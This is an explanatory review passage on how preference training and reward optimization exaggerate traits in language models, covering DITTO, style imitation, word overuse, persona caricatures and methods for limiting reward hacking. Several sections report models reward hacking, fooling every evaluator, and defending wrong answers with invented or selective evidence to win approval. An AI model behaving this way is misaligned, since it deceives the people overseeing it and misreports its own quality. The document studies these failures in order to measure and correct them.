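A person who wants a model to write in their style may have only a handful of samples. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), which turns fewer than ten demonstrations into a large set of comparisons. It first fine-tunes a model briefly on the demonstrations. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DITTO labels each one as worse than the person's. After training on these comparisons with DPO, the model writes new answers and the process repeats.

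In DITTO, 70% of the comparisons rank a demonstration above the current model's answer, 20% rank a demonstration above an earlier version's answer, and 10% rank a later version's answer above an earlier one's. Like D-REX, DITTO creates a ranking without asking anyone to judge quality. But it always puts the demonstrations at the top, so a model answer better than the person's would still count as worse.

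Shaikh and colleagues nevertheless argue that DITTO can outperform the demonstrator. They adapt the D-REX theorem and show that this is certain if

J(π*) − r(demonstrations) > α KL(π̂ ‖ π*) − α KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)

Here π̂ is the trained policy, r is the true reward, and J is the average reward minus a KL penalty with weight α. The policy π* has the highest possible J. This condition offers less assurance than it seems to. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the average reward of π̂ is exactly

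J(π*) − α KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + α KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)

Substituting this into the condition reduces it to the statement that π̂ earns more reward than the demonstrations. The condition therefore restates the conclusion and gives no independent way to tell when the conclusion will hold.

In tests with 20 authors and seven samples from each, GPT-4 judged which of two texts sounded more like the author. DITTO won an average of 77% of its comparisons with other methods, and supervised fine-tuning on the same samples won about 65%. In a separate study, 16 people demonstrated how they write emails and then chose between outputs without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of these comparisons, supervised fine-tuning 55.5%, and GPT-4 with the person's own samples in its prompt 51.6%.

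These results show that DITTO imitates people better than the alternatives. They don't show whether it outperforms people or exaggerates their habits, because none of the comparisons pitted its output against the person's own writing. A judge who must pick the text that sounds more like an author might favor some exaggeration, just as people recognized caricatures of familiar faces faster than accurate drawings.

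Performance did decline when the process was repeated for more than six rounds, which Shaikh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Replacing the reference model with the latest version in every round did more damage, lowering the win rate in one test from 70.1% to 45.8%. The student described earlier broke down under a similar arrangement, in which it measured its progress against a constantly changing version of itself.

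A newer method lets the reward change while the demonstrations stay fixed. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers, and rewards answers that match the demonstrations. It combines this reward with an automatic check that the answer is correct. If the policy began to overdo a habit, the discriminator could learn to identify the policy's answers by the excess. The paper reports closer matches in style and less reward hacking in three domains, with no loss of accuracy. But the policy learns to match only the features that the discriminator uses, and training can be unstable.

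### Fine-tuned and prompted imitations

Users can also ask a trained model to imitate an author. *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023) quotes a writer who asked a model to imitate the actor and author Rupert Everett and got a "shallow campy weird facsimile". Prompting a model with instructions or samples does not train it further, so any exaggeration in the output is not direct evidence about optimizing a reward for that style.

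Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared prompting with supervised fine-tuning. Three AI models and writers trained in graduate creative-writing programs imitated 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Twenty-eight readers with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated members of the public read the passages in pairs, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

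The trained readers strongly preferred the human imitations to those from prompted models. Their odds of choosing the AI passage were 0.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 0.13 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference. These preferences reversed after the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors, with the odds rising to 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality. General readers favored the fine-tuned passages even more strongly. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers.

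Fine-tuning also removed much of what made the text recognizable as AI writing. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Measurable stylistic features, especially the number of clichés, accounted for about 16% of the link between a passage's detection score and the trained readers' dislike of it before fine-tuning, and almost none afterward.

This fine-tuning trained the model to copy the authors' books and did not optimize an inferred reward. The result therefore suggests that copying can replace a model's existing habits with an author's, but it is not evidence about what happens when a model extrapolates beyond the author. The fine-tuned model was also compared with other imitators, not with the authors, so its success does not mean that it wrote better than the authors or avoided exaggerating their style.

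Newer models still have trouble imitating ordinary people from a prompt. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. Most of the models' texts formed their own clusters, well apart from the reviewers' texts. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it had copied phrases and whole sentences from the samples. The models failed mainly by keeping their own styles rather than by exaggerating the reviewers' styles.

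### The style that training leaves behind

Those persistent habits probably come in part from the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) measured the habits in *Do LLMs write like humans?* by giving each model about 500 words of a human text, asking it to write 500 more in the same style, and comparing the result with what the author wrote next. The texts included fiction, news, academic writing and transcripts of speech.

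GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as the human authors, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) 2.1 times as often. The word "tapestry" was 155 times as common and appeared in 23% of its texts. The base versions of Meta's Llama 3 used grammatical features at close to human rates, while the chatbot versions differed much more. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

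This is exaggeration relative to human authors but not a caricature of any of them, because the models used the same constructions whether they were continuing a novel or a news report. In Perkins's terms, they resemble the cartoonist who lengthens every nose. Edited text shows a similar pattern. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised people's essays used 57% to 90% more adjectives than the drafts and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns, while human revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

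The comparison between base and chatbot models suggests that later training is the cause, but it does not show which stage is responsible, because that training includes both copying examples and learning from preferences. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) notes that little research has examined how either stage affects the variety of a model's grammar.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human preferences could explain the overused words. They had the base and chatbot versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The chatbot used "underscore" 125 times per million words, 29 times the base model's rate of 4.3. Its use of "nuanced" was more than 80 times higher, but the base model used that word only about once in 2.3 million words, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Of the 814 words that the chatbot used significantly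 more often than the base model, 813 were also more common in the chatbot's text than in the real abstracts.

The researchers then made pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one containing many of these words and the other few. They recruited raters from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire people for this work. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, and raters preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

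Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.1. If that whole advantage came from a single rare word, optimizing the reward with λ at 10 would make the word about 2.7 times as common. A 29-fold increase would require a λ of about 34. In the experiment, the advantage was spread over many words, so each word's increase should be smaller. The raters' preference could have contributed to the overuse, but it explains the full increase only if optimization was very strong. Training may also have exaggerated the preference, as reward models did with jargon, or the fine-tuning examples may already have contained too many of these words.

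The word "nuanced" does not fit the explanation well. Raters chose the version with more favored words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put readers off, but they had not planned this comparison and call for more data.

### Caricatures of social groups

Prompting can also produce caricatures of groups. Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write as members of 15 groups, including a neutral "person", and tested the answers for caricature in two steps. They first trained a classifier to distinguish a group's answers on a topic from those of the neutral "person". If the classifier could not tell them apart, the group's answers did not count as a caricature, because nothing in them identified the group.

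The second step measures exaggeration. GPT-4 wrote one set of texts as a member of the group with no topic, and another on the topic as a neutral person. Words that were unusually common in one set or the other defined a scale running from the topic to the group. With s as a text's average position on this scale, the score is

exaggeration = [s(group and topic) − s(topic only)] / [s(group only) − s(topic only)]

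A score of 0 means the answers are as focused on the topic as a neutral person's, and a score of 1 means they resemble what GPT-4 writes about the group when given no topic. If the positions were 0.1 for the topic alone, 0.5 for the group alone and 0.4 for the answers, the score would be 0.75.

In simulated interviews, the classifier distinguished every group from the neutral person more than 95% of the time. In simulated forum posts, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas were the most exaggerated. When the topic was computers and electronics, for example, posts by a simulated nonbinary person focused on identity instead. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific questions, perhaps because they gave the model less to write about besides the persona.

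The score does not detect every stereotype. Simulated women had low scores, even though GPT-4 wrote posts for them about how much they liked their new vacuum cleaners. GPT-4 wrote these posts even without an assigned topic, but the method detects only answers that drift away from the topic toward the group.

The method also compares GPT-4's simulations with its own default answers rather than with real people's answers. If members of a group do mention their identity more often when discussing a topic, an accurate simulation would also score higher. Because the experiment used only the finished GPT-4, it cannot show whether preference training made these portrayals more exaggerated. Testing that would require giving the same prompts to one model before and after preference training.

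## Telling improvement from exaggeration and limiting the exaggeration

Before training a policy, developers can check for exaggeration by testing the inferred reward on behavior that goes beyond the demonstrator's. This requires a trusted measure of quality, such as a game score or a program that checks answers. If the reward keeps rising where the trusted measure falls, optimizing the reward will probably produce a caricature.

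Testing the reward on familiar behavior is unreliable and can even favor the reward that is less accurate on new behavior. Tien and colleagues measured how far learned rewards were from the true reward, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. On the feeding robot's training recordings, a reward learned from slightly noisy labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than one learned from perfect labels (0.165). On the behavior that appeared during reinforcement learning, the order reversed, and the reward learned from perfect labels was closer (0.130 against 0.164).

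For language models, a reward model's ordinary test scores partly predict how good a policy optimized against it will be. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on increasingly noisy labels and optimized a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with policy quality of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to very different policies.

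Even a test on new behavior covers only the behaviors someone thought to include. For example, nobody had tested the robot arm's reward model on fast spinning before the arm learned to do it.

### Comparing outputs matched on the suspect trait

After training, developers can compare old and new answers that have the same amount of a suspect trait, as Singhal and colleagues did with length. If the new answers are still better, something besides that trait has improved. If the advantage disappears, it came with the trait, although in the case of length, some of the added text may have been useful.

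Answers should be compared with other answers to the same prompt. Some questions need longer answers than others, so a correlation across all prompts mixes differences between questions with differences between answers. Lamparth and colleagues show how misleading this can be by retesting a correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. The correction estimates how reward depends on length across all prompts and subtracts that estimate from each score.

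Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 overall, but slightly increased it among answers to the same prompt, from 0.103 to 0.116. In one model, a mild preference for longer answers (+0.088) became a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.228). The same-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-n sampling, which compares only answers to the same prompt. With another model, the correction lowered best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics from 71.5% to 67.9%.

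### Measuring how far each trait has moved

Brennan's rule suggests a simple measure of exaggeration for any trait that developers can count:

exaggeration = (policy − reference model) / (demonstrator − reference model)

A value of 1 means the policy shows the trait as much as the demonstrator does, and a value of 2 means it has moved twice as far from the reference model as the demonstrator has. In the shopping experiment, the student that picked up its teacher's planted mistake had a value of about 2.7 at λ = 1.4.

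This calculation doesn't need a trusted measure of quality, but it also doesn't show whether movement is good or bad. For example, a robot that is supposed to run far should score well above 1 on distance. The ratio is also unreliable for traits on which the demonstrator and the reference model barely differ.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained policy's own answers, and suggest adding other traits such as formatting and hedging. They note that averages can hide changes. For example, a policy that made half its answers much too long and half much too short could have a normal average length. Tracking can also miss traits that developers didn't think to list, such as a tendency to mention goblins.

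### Raising the scaling factor in steps

If developers have a trusted measure of quality, they can train policies at several values of λ and find where quality stops rising. In the distillation experiments, a λ of 1.25 often helped, while larger values could do harm. The differences near the peak are usually small, so each setting needs several training runs. Developers also have to find the peak again for each new task or reward model.

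Changing the reward can change how strongly a given λ drives optimization. Fein and colleagues corrected several reward models for a bias against hedged answers. In one of them, the correction shrank the average gap between the scores of good and bad answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. With the same λ, optimization would then weaken roughly as much as if λ had been cut to a quarter. Every trait would probably move less, which a developer could mistake for a successful correction. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise reporting the spread of reward scores before and after any change.

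### Having people judge the results

People who judge the optimized answers can see exaggerations that were absent from the original comparisons. Someone who always preferred 150-word answers to 50-word answers may well reject a 600-word answer. For open-ended writing, such judgments are often the closest available measure of the true reward.

But optimization may have exploited the judges' weaknesses. Lamparth and colleagues collect several examples. People tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs, and they notice fewer factual errors in assertive text. In one experiment, models trained with human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Evaluators' approval rose while correctness barely changed. These evaluators had limited time and might have judged more accurately with more.

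AI judges can become less reliable during training too. In another experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a weak model graded answers against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger models rejected the weak model's judgment on 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. A fresh judgment is therefore most useful when it comes from a different person or model than the one that supplied the reward.

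### When no trusted measure exists

Without a trusted measure, developers can still track traits and look for disagreement among independent judges. These checks can reveal suspicious changes in a policy, but they can't establish that the policy is better than its demonstrator.

A partial measure may help, such as checking the facts in an open-ended answer. But the choice of measure matters, because in an experiment described below, a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same while its accuracy on open questions fell sharply. If nobody can verify an improvement, there is a good case for keeping the policy close to the demonstrator, at least on traits that are easy to overdo.

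### A heavier penalty or an earlier stop

Increasing the KL penalty and stopping training earlier both keep the policy near its starting point, which limits improvement as well as exaggeration. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty may do no more than early stopping.

Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty on their simulated robots. They trained a classifier to distinguish the original recordings from an optimized policy's behavior, then penalized behavior it classified as unlike the recordings. The penalty didn't help at any strength they tried. The classifier stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, and the policy appears to have exploited errors in both the classifier and the reward.

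Caution at one stage of training can also cause trouble later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines reasoning models that first learn from fixed data and then continue training on their own answers, and reports that a stronger pull toward the reference model in the first stage can increase reward hacking in the second. Lamparth and colleagues note in their review that when feedback is noisy, a DPO penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimization can also prevent the policy from unlearning mistakes it copied from demonstrations.

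### Pessimism across several reward models

Another way to limit exaggeration is to train several reward models and distrust answers they disagree on. Suppose three models score one answer 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and another answer 0.5, 3.0 and 4.0. The second answer has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.1, but the first has the higher minimum, 2.0 against 0.5. A policy trained to maximize the minimum score would favor the first.

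Several methods apply this idea. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution and derives a reward that accounts for the uncertainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the worst case over the implicit rewards of several DPO models.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested groups of reward models on human comparisons. An AI judge preferred policies trained or selected with a group to those that used a single model, but the groups did not prevent several cases of reward hacking. For example, summaries still grew longer because all the models favored length. Models built from the same pretrained network may share its blind spots, so the researchers also tested groups whose members had been pretrained separately.

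*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why adding reward models has a limited effect. If their errors are independent and average to zero, the gap between the expected true reward and the best achievable value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models. Going from one model to nine would cut the gap to about a third. If the models share a bias, adding more only brings the policy closer to what that bias favors.

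*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limit in a model trained on the combined judgment of several evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator. After an initial improvement, accuracy on school mathematics still fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found answers that fooled all the evaluators.

Running several reward models also takes a lot of computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less because they share most of one network or average the weights of several. Pessimism also penalizes unfamiliar behavior even when that behavior is good. For instance, Bayesian REX's pessimistic estimate rejected the best Breakout policy.

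### New comparisons from the optimized policy

Developers can also collect comparisons of the trained policy's behavior, add them to the data and train again. This can supply evidence that the original examples lacked. Adding two recordings was enough to correct Bayesian REX's ranking of the Breakout policies.

Tien and colleagues had less success in a preliminary test. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten attempts by the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the older recordings, and briefly retrained the reward and the policy. The reward model remained very accurate on test comparisons, but the policies still performed poorly.

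The test doesn't show why. Each correction may have left the optimizer free to find another error, or the retraining may have been too brief. New comparisons also take human effort in every round, and they help only if the judges recognize the exaggeration.

### Keeping a trait at the demonstrator's level

For traits with a right amount, developers can reward closeness to the demonstrator's level while optimizing everything else. In the earlier example about substance and length, cutting the reward's weight on length from 0.3 to 0.05 at λ = 6 would keep average length at the demonstrator's level. Substance would improve as much as before, and true value would rise by 0.645 instead of falling by 0.48.

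The result is this good because the demonstrator's average length happens to be ideal in that example. If demonstrators wrote too little or too much, the policy would too. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) mentions a related approach that uses additional human demonstrations to calibrate the reward model.

A single target is also crude when some prompts need more of a trait than others. Lamparth and colleagues review an experiment in which Bu and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of handling length. Balancing the training data shortened answers to 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning. The resulting policy won 25% of its comparisons and lost 45%. Bu and colleagues' own method learned how much length should count for each prompt. Its policy won 37% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 28%, with answers averaging 228 tokens instead of 261. This was a single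 training run with an AI judge, but it suggests that adjusting the influence of length works better than removing it.

### Sampling from the better part of the demonstrator's range

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a restraint called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as an alternative to maximizing a goal that leaves out something people care about, as when a system tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

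A quantilizer ranks the demonstrator's possible actions by inferred reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q at 10%, a program could draw many answers from a model that imitates the demonstrator, keep the best tenth and choose one of those at random. No answer can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the demonstrator:

P(answer) ≤ P_demonstrator(answer) / q

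The quantilizer's average harm is therefore at most 1/q times the demonstrator's, however wrong the inferred reward is. If the demonstrator's actions cause 1 unit of harm on average, a 10% quantilizer's actions cause at most 10 units on average.

A KL penalty gives no such limit. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, a policy could raise the frequency of one-in-a-million answers to 1% while adding little KL divergence. A 10% quantilizer could raise it to at most one in 100,000. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since it makes an answer at most n times as likely.

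The limit on harm doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the worked example, choosing from the higher-scoring half of the demonstrator's answers raises true value by 0.18, about three times the gain from the best value of λ. Choosing from the top 10% lowers it by 0.13, because the highest-scoring answers are too long.

Quantilization also rules out behavior the demonstrator would never produce, such as a robot running when every demonstration shows it crawling. *When to use quantilization* argues that the method is best when some fairly common actions are much better than the demonstrator's average. Otherwise, plain imitation is usually better.

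### Removing a bias from the reward model

Developers can instead try to remove a known bias from the reward model. Fein and colleagues do this without retraining it. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, from which it computes the score. The researchers average these lists over many long answers and over many short ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents length. They then remove that direction from every new answer:

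corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The term p · h measures how far the answer lies along the length direction. Everything at right angles to that direction stays the same.

They tested this on the mathematics problems described earlier. The table shows how often each reward model scored a concise or verbose correct answer above a wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise answers, before and after | Verbose answers, before and after |
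|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% and 45.8% | 83.7% and 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% and 78.9% | 67.5% and 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% and 84.5% | 71.0% and 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% and 81.9% | 56.2% and 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% and 75.3% | 67.7% and 69.8% |

The correction greatly reduced the penalty on verbose answers in three of the four newer models, with almost no loss on concise ones. It had little effect on Skywork-Llama-8B. The older model's accuracy on verbose answers fell to about chance, which suggests that its earlier choices had depended on length and that it could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

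The side effects on general accuracy were small. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-n sampling, the correction improved answers to general instructions with four of the five models, according to a judge that adjusts for length. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all the gain came from the older model.

The method failed on sycophancy. After the researchers removed the direction for agreeing with the user, AllenAI-Llama-8B followed correct suggestions on mathematics questions 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%, and wrong suggestions 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%. Agreement seems to share a direction with information the model needs, so removing that direction also damages the information.

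### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

A correction that works on its target trait can still make another trait worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and they produced an example with a simple length penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four training runs per setting. One of the tests was TriviaQA, which consists of factual questions without answer choices. The model also stated its confidence in each answer.

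| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became less accurate on open questions and more confident in its answers. Calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.25 to 0.41. Most of this increase came from the loss of accuracy, since stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

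Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the model saved words by dropping expressions of doubt. Reward models often encourage this. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when a correct answer began with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. It also used only one policy and one reward model, and the size of the accuracy loss at the heaviest penalty is uncertain (the 95% range for accuracy is 29% to 52%).

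Removing one bias can strengthen another, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a reward gives length a weight of 0.3 and confidence a weight of 0.2, and a correction sets the weight on length to zero. The shift in confidence depends on how the two traits are correlated in the reference model's answers, by the covariance rule from the section on optimization. The table assumes that each trait has a variance of 1 and that neither is correlated with anything else in the reward.

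| Covariance of length and confidence | Shift in confidence before correction | Shift after correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (longer answers hedge more) | 0.05λ | 0.20λ |
| 0 | 0.20λ | 0.20λ |
| +0.5 (longer answers hedge less) | 0.35λ | 0.20λ |

In the first row, the reward for length had kept confidence lower because longer answers contained more hedging, so removing it quadruples the shift in confidence. In the last row, the same correction makes the policy less overconfident.

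### Why a fixed test set cannot show the difference

The reward model and its correction are identical in all three rows, so any test that scores a fixed set of answers gives the same result for all three. The outcomes differ because the reference models differ. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four reference models for which the same correction leads to four outcomes: a clean improvement, an improvement that also shifts another unwanted trait, a relocated bias that does not improve true reward, and an overcorrection that lowers true reward. Any score computed on the fixed test set is the same in all four cases, even if the test includes each answer's true reward.

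Fixed tests are still useful despite the theorem, because they can show that a correction failed to reduce its target. But adding more questions or traits to the test doesn't solve the problem if the answers don't come from the trained policy.

A second theorem shows that testing the policies' own outputs does distinguish the four outcomes. Developers train one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then compare their true reward and the average level of each unwanted trait. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. They are hard to obtain in practice because the test needs a trusted measure of quality and a complete list of unwanted traits. With an incomplete list, the test can show only that the bias did not move to any listed trait.

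Lamparth and colleagues recommend applying the correction at partial strength if quality falls. If half the correction improves the policy, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction probably removed something useful along with the bias. They also recommend repeating the test with at least two reference models.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in learned rewards and found that none had enough reported evidence to establish a clean improvement. For five methods, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. One of these two, the direction-removal method, lowered quality with one of five reward models. Twelve other methods improved the policy's outputs, but their papers did not report the effects on a full set of other traits. The papers on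 the remaining thirteen did not measure or isolate the effect on the policy's quality, so some of those methods may work well even though no one has shown it.
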